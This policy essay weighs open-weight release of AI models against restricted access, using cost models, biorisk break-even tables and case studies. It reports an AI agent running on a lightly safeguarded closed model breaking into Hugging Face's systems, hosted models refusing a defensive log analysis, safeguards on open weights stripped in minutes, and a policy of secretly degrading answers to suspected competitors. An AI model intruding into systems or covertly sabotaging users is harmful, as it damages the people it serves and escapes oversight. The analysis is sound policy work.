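A smith had to forge each pair of forceps, but anyone can copy a model's weights for almost nothing. Running the model can be much harder. Commey reports that Kimi K3, an open-weight model released by the Chinese company Moonshot in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, and Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI chips to run it. By contrast, the smaller version of OpenAI's gpt-oss needs only 16 gigabytes of memory, about as much as a good laptop has. Gomes cites a 2024 survey that found public cloud centres with AI chips in only 30 countries. A hospital in another country could be free to use Kimi K3 but have no local machine that can run it, much as many countries had licences for HIV medicines but no seller.

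A model can also supply some of the know-how that written instructions leave out. A scientist can describe a failed experiment to an AI model and get suggestions, which British physicists could not get from a journal article when their laser wouldn't work. This could help a company like Afrigen learn to make vaccines. It could also help an untrained person make a dangerous virus, although neither would get equipment or practice from the model.

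Weights are less useful for building the next model. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma argue in *Open-Access AI* (2024) that no outsider could have turned Meta's Llama 2 into Llama 3, because Meta did not release the training data. They also point out that programmers can contribute improvements to an open-source project such as Linux, but not to a model's weights. They may underestimate what outsiders can do with further training. In January 2025, DeepSeek made smaller models from Meta and Alibaba much better at reasoning by training them on answers from its R1 model. The historical evidence that openness encourages later inventions therefore applies to AI, but more to adapting models than to creating new ones from scratch.

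Developers cannot recall weights that people have downloaded. By contrast, Moderna narrowed its patent pledge after 17 months, and Anthropic could turn off Fable 5 for everyone. A developer who waits can still release the weights later.

AI developers also keep exclusive control for a much shorter time. The Chamberlens kept it for about a century, while AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* finds that the best open-weight models match the hacking ability of closed models released four to seven months earlier. The shorter period limits both the deaths that withholding can cause and the deaths it can prevent. The gap could widen again if developers stopped publishing their best weights. The R Street Institute notes that China appears to be considering limits on foreign access to its most advanced models.

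### Commey's model of who withholding delays

Restricting a model can backfire if attackers find a substitute faster than defenders do. Commey's 2026 model starts with a laboratory that already has a dual-use AI system and three groups that might use it. Sophisticated attackers, such as governments and organised criminals, can steal the weights or get a similar system elsewhere. Opportunistic attackers use whatever is easy to obtain. Defenders are the many people and organisations that protect computer systems. The laboratory has four options:

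- controlled access
- a head start for selected defenders, then public release of the weights
- immediate release of the weights with safeguards
- immediate release with minimal safeguards

Under controlled access, sophisticated attackers and defenders each have a constant chance of finding a substitute at any moment. Commey's starting rates are 0.95 a year for the attackers and 0.70 for defenders, which mean average waits of 1.05 and 1.43 years. Release gives a group something new only if it has not already found a substitute:

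**expected capability added by release after t years = usefulness × e^(−rate × t)**

If the system has a usefulness of 1 for everyone, release adds 0.39 for sophisticated attackers after one year and 0.50 for defenders, which favours release. But opportunistic attackers have almost no other way to get such a system, so release adds nearly 1 for them.

Commey then adds estimates of the harm from attacks, the wider benefits of access and the disadvantage of being unable to withdraw the weights. With the starting values, the best policy is a head start of about 21 months, which does slightly better than immediate release with safeguards. Commey also tried 2,048 other combinations of values. Immediate release with safeguards did best in 44% of them, a head start in 31%, controlled access in 18% and release with minimal safeguards in 7%.

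A head start works only if defenders finish protecting their systems before attackers find a substitute. If defenders take five months on average and attackers take just over a year, a one-year head start gives a typical defender a 70% chance of finishing in time. If defenders take two years and attackers take three months, the chance is 11%, and even an unlimited head start would barely raise it.

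The model's numbers are illustrative, and the percentages depend heavily on which values Commey chose to try. With wider ranges, controlled access did best in 32% of combinations and safeguarded release in 33%. The starting values give safeguarded release more than four times the yearly benefit of controlled access. Commey varied the size of this advantage but never reversed it, so the model can't show whether open weights are more beneficial.

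Some of the other assumptions are doubtful. One is that attackers and defenders find substitutes independently, although a single leak could supply both. Another is that safeguards on open weights initially deter 62% of opportunistic misuse. One skilled person could remove the safeguards and post the result publicly, and opportunistic attackers would then only have to find and download it.

### A break-even example

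A simpler calculation compares the lives lost to delay with the expected deaths from misuse. The numbers here are illustrative. Suppose a developer can publish a model's weights now or offer only hosted access for six months, after which someone else will publish an equally capable model. The model helps with diseases that kill 10 million people a year, and prevents 1% of deaths among the patients it reaches. Publishing the weights would raise the share of patients it reaches by 10 percentage points.

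10,000,000 × 0.01 × 0.10 × 0.5 = 5,000 deaths from delay

Early release might also make a catastrophe more likely during those six months, for example by helping someone start an epidemic. The expected deaths on each side are equal when:

**increase in the chance of catastrophe = deaths from delay ÷ deaths in the catastrophe**

| Deaths in the catastrophe | Break-even increase if delay costs 5,000 lives | Break-even increase if delay costs 500 lives |
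|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 5 percentage points | 0.5 points |
| 1 million | 0.5 points | 0.05 points |
| 10 million | 0.05 points | 0.005 points |

If a catastrophe would kill a million people and delaying release would lead to 5,000 deaths, release saves lives on average only if it raises the chance of catastrophe by less than one in 200. The last column might apply if hosted access already provided most of the benefit, or if clinical trials delayed that benefit.

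Published estimates of the risk are too close to these thresholds to settle the matter. *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* considers AI that helps many more science graduates make viruses as complex as influenza and plan attacks with them. It estimates that the yearly chance of a lone attacker causing an epidemic might rise from 0.15% to 1.0%, adding 12,000 expected deaths a year, which implies about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic. Over six months, that is 6,000 expected deaths, slightly more than the 5,000 from delay. But the estimate covers AI's whole effect, including any misuse of hosted models. If open weights accounted for half of it, the expected deaths would fall to 3,000, and release would save more people than it killed.

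*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity. The median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI gained several abilities, including matching a top team of virologists on a laboratory problem-solving test. Over six months, that increase would mean 600 expected deaths if the epidemic killed 100,000 people, and 6,000 if it killed a million.

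The break-even formula treats a small chance of a million deaths as equal to the certain loss of a few thousand people, although many people would put more weight on avoiding the larger disaster. It also leaves out attacks that release would prevent by helping defenders. If release prevented more attacks than it enabled, it would save lives by reducing attacks as well as through its other benefits.

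Much larger benefits can justify much larger risks. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) considers an AI, far more capable than people, that could cure ageing and raise average remaining life expectancy from 40 years to 1,400. Launching it would increase average remaining life expectancy as long as the chance of it killing everyone was below 97%, since 3% of 1,400 years is 42 years, which is more than the current 40. If the AI raised remaining life expectancy only to 60 years, the threshold would be 33%. Bostrom also finds that delaying the launch to make the AI safer is often worthwhile.

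These thresholds are based only on people alive now. Extinction would count as far worse if future generations were included, and Bostrom said in an online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that he would not, all things considered, endorse counting only present people. In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström calls the paper's case for speed abhorrent in present circumstances. Moreover, the calculation is about whether to launch such an AI at all, and a developer that launched one could provide the medical benefits without publishing the weights.

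### The case for openness

If a few companies control the best AI, they could decide who gets to do research, compete with them or defend a network. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) warns of "digital feudalism", in which everyone else has to rent essential tools. Konwinski, in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, gives the example of a policy under which Anthropic could secretly worsen its model's answers to people who seemed to be training a competitor. Anthropic reversed the policy after researchers objected, but Konwinski thinks the company should never have assumed it had the right to make that decision.

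Open weights reduce this dependence because users can keep the version they have. But users still rely on a few wealthy companies for the next version, and AI Frontiers acknowledges that those companies may stop sharing. Konwinski wants a well-funded research commons, with its own computing power and access to leading models, rather than unconditional openness.

Supporters also argue that outsiders can find problems that a developer misses or hides. Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter from Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and other companies, compares this to the public scrutiny of open-source software. Google and OpenAI had also signed by 27 July, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). Nvidia has an interest in the spread of open models because it sells the chips they run on. The comparison with software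 is also imperfect because, as Nobel and colleagues point out, outsiders can find a bias in a model but may be unable to trace its cause without the training data. Developers could also let independent researchers inspect weights privately instead of releasing them, but they might then choose the friendliest researchers.

The best recent example of defenders needing open weights comes from Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In July 2026, an AI agent broke into some of its systems. According to Commey, the company's security team tried to analyse more than 17,000 of the agent's recorded actions using hosted models, which refused because the records contained real attack commands. The team finished the analysis on its own computers with GLM 5.2, an open-weight model.

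The intruder itself ran on closed AI, mainly an unreleased OpenAI research model that the company was testing with reduced safeguards. Keeping the model's weights private had not contained it. But this was one incident, and better arrangements for vetted users might have solved the problem. Hugging Face recommended keeping safeguards on hosted models and having an approved model of one's own ready for emergencies.

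### The case for restriction

A developer who discovers a dangerous ability after publishing a model's weights can't withdraw them. Anthropic's *Our position on open-weights models* gives this as one reason open weights may be riskier than hosted models. The risk is a strong reason to test a model thoroughly before release, but a weaker reason to withhold it indefinitely. Anthropic earns money from closed models, and a company in that position could keep finding reasons to delay release. Once an equally capable open-weight model exists, withholding another one protects people much less and may still hinder defenders.

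Attackers can also remove a model's safeguards, and Gomes cites AISI's finding that this can take minutes and a few dozen training examples. Supporters of openness reply that other safeguards would remain. For example, a company that sells synthetic DNA can refuse to make dangerous sequences, whatever model the customer used. But this works only if nearly all suppliers check their orders. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, wants the United States to develop safer open-weight models, and Anthropic has worked on training methods that might help. If safeguards became very hard to remove, the case for restriction would be much weaker.

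Restriction can also give defenders time to prepare. AISI warns that they have less time now that open-weight models are catching up faster, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. Anthropic worries that AI might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while a defence would take years, so a lead of a few months is more useful for repairing software than for preparing for a pandemic. Gaining several years would require developers in other countries to hold back their models too. Anthropic thinks China might cooperate on tests for this biological danger, because an epidemic would also threaten China.

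The two sides agree more than their rhetoric suggests. Anthropic opposes a ban on open weights and wants mandatory safety tests for all highly capable models, open or closed. AI Frontiers would accept independent tests before release if necessary. They differ over what to do when the results are unclear. AI Frontiers would allow release unless there was good evidence of an unacceptable risk. In August 2025, it wrote that the best models gave attackers only negligible advantages. Less than a year later, Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of serious software flaws, so waiting for firm evidence can mean acting too late.

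### Intermediate choices

Developers can delay release until defenders are ready. OpenAI published the largest version of GPT-2, an early language model, 264 days after announcing it in 2019. Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights after 11 days. The right delay depends on how quickly people can protect themselves, so neither delay can be judged by its length alone. Commey suggests tying release to milestones such as tested software fixes and help for organisations that can't install them alone. A final deadline would keep a developer from using unmet milestones to justify waiting indefinitely.

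Published criteria make decisions easier to predict and challenge. Liu (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, describes a policy that DeepSeek issued on 3 December 2026. For each type of risk, the company compares a new model with those already available:

| Level | Ability in the risk area | Condition for publishing weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the best open-weight model | Passes the safety tests |
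| L2 | At least equal to the best open-weight model, but below the best hosted models | Extra risk analysis, strict safeguards and committee approval |
| L3 | At least equal to the best hosted models | Committee approval and tests showing a sufficient margin of safety |

DeepSeek tests the weights without the filters from its hosted service, because others could run the model without them. A weakness of comparing models with those already published is that if one reckless company published a very dangerous model, slightly weaker ones would drop to L1. This resembles the unilateralist's curse, because the least cautious developer would loosen the standard for everyone else. DeepSeek also enforces the policy itself.

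Criteria for vetted access should cover independent researchers and small organisations as well as large companies. Developers could publish how many applicants they reject and how long decisions take, and let people appeal. Commey proposes an emergency mode for identified security teams, with isolated workspaces and records that nobody can secretly alter. With such a mode, the Hugging Face team might have been able to use a hosted model.

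Gomes suggests subsidising poor countries' access to AI on monitored cloud computers. This could reach hospitals that don't have the chips to run a large model, and make misuse easier to detect. A subsidy would pay for much more use of a cheap model. Commey reports AISI's estimate that a long hacking test costs about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. The cheaper model may not do the work as well, though. Hosted access leaves a country dependent on foreign companies and governments, which could cut it off overnight, as the shutdown of Fable 5 showed. A contract could require notice and a backup supplier, but a government order might override it.

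Developers can also release a narrow tool or its results and keep the general model private. AlphaFold's free database, for example, supplies protein shapes. A company could similarly publish software repairs, or let drug companies test molecules its private model designed. This works best when the developer knows what people need and the results are hard to misuse. It is much less useful to a scientist with an unusual question or a doctor working in a language the developer has ignored.
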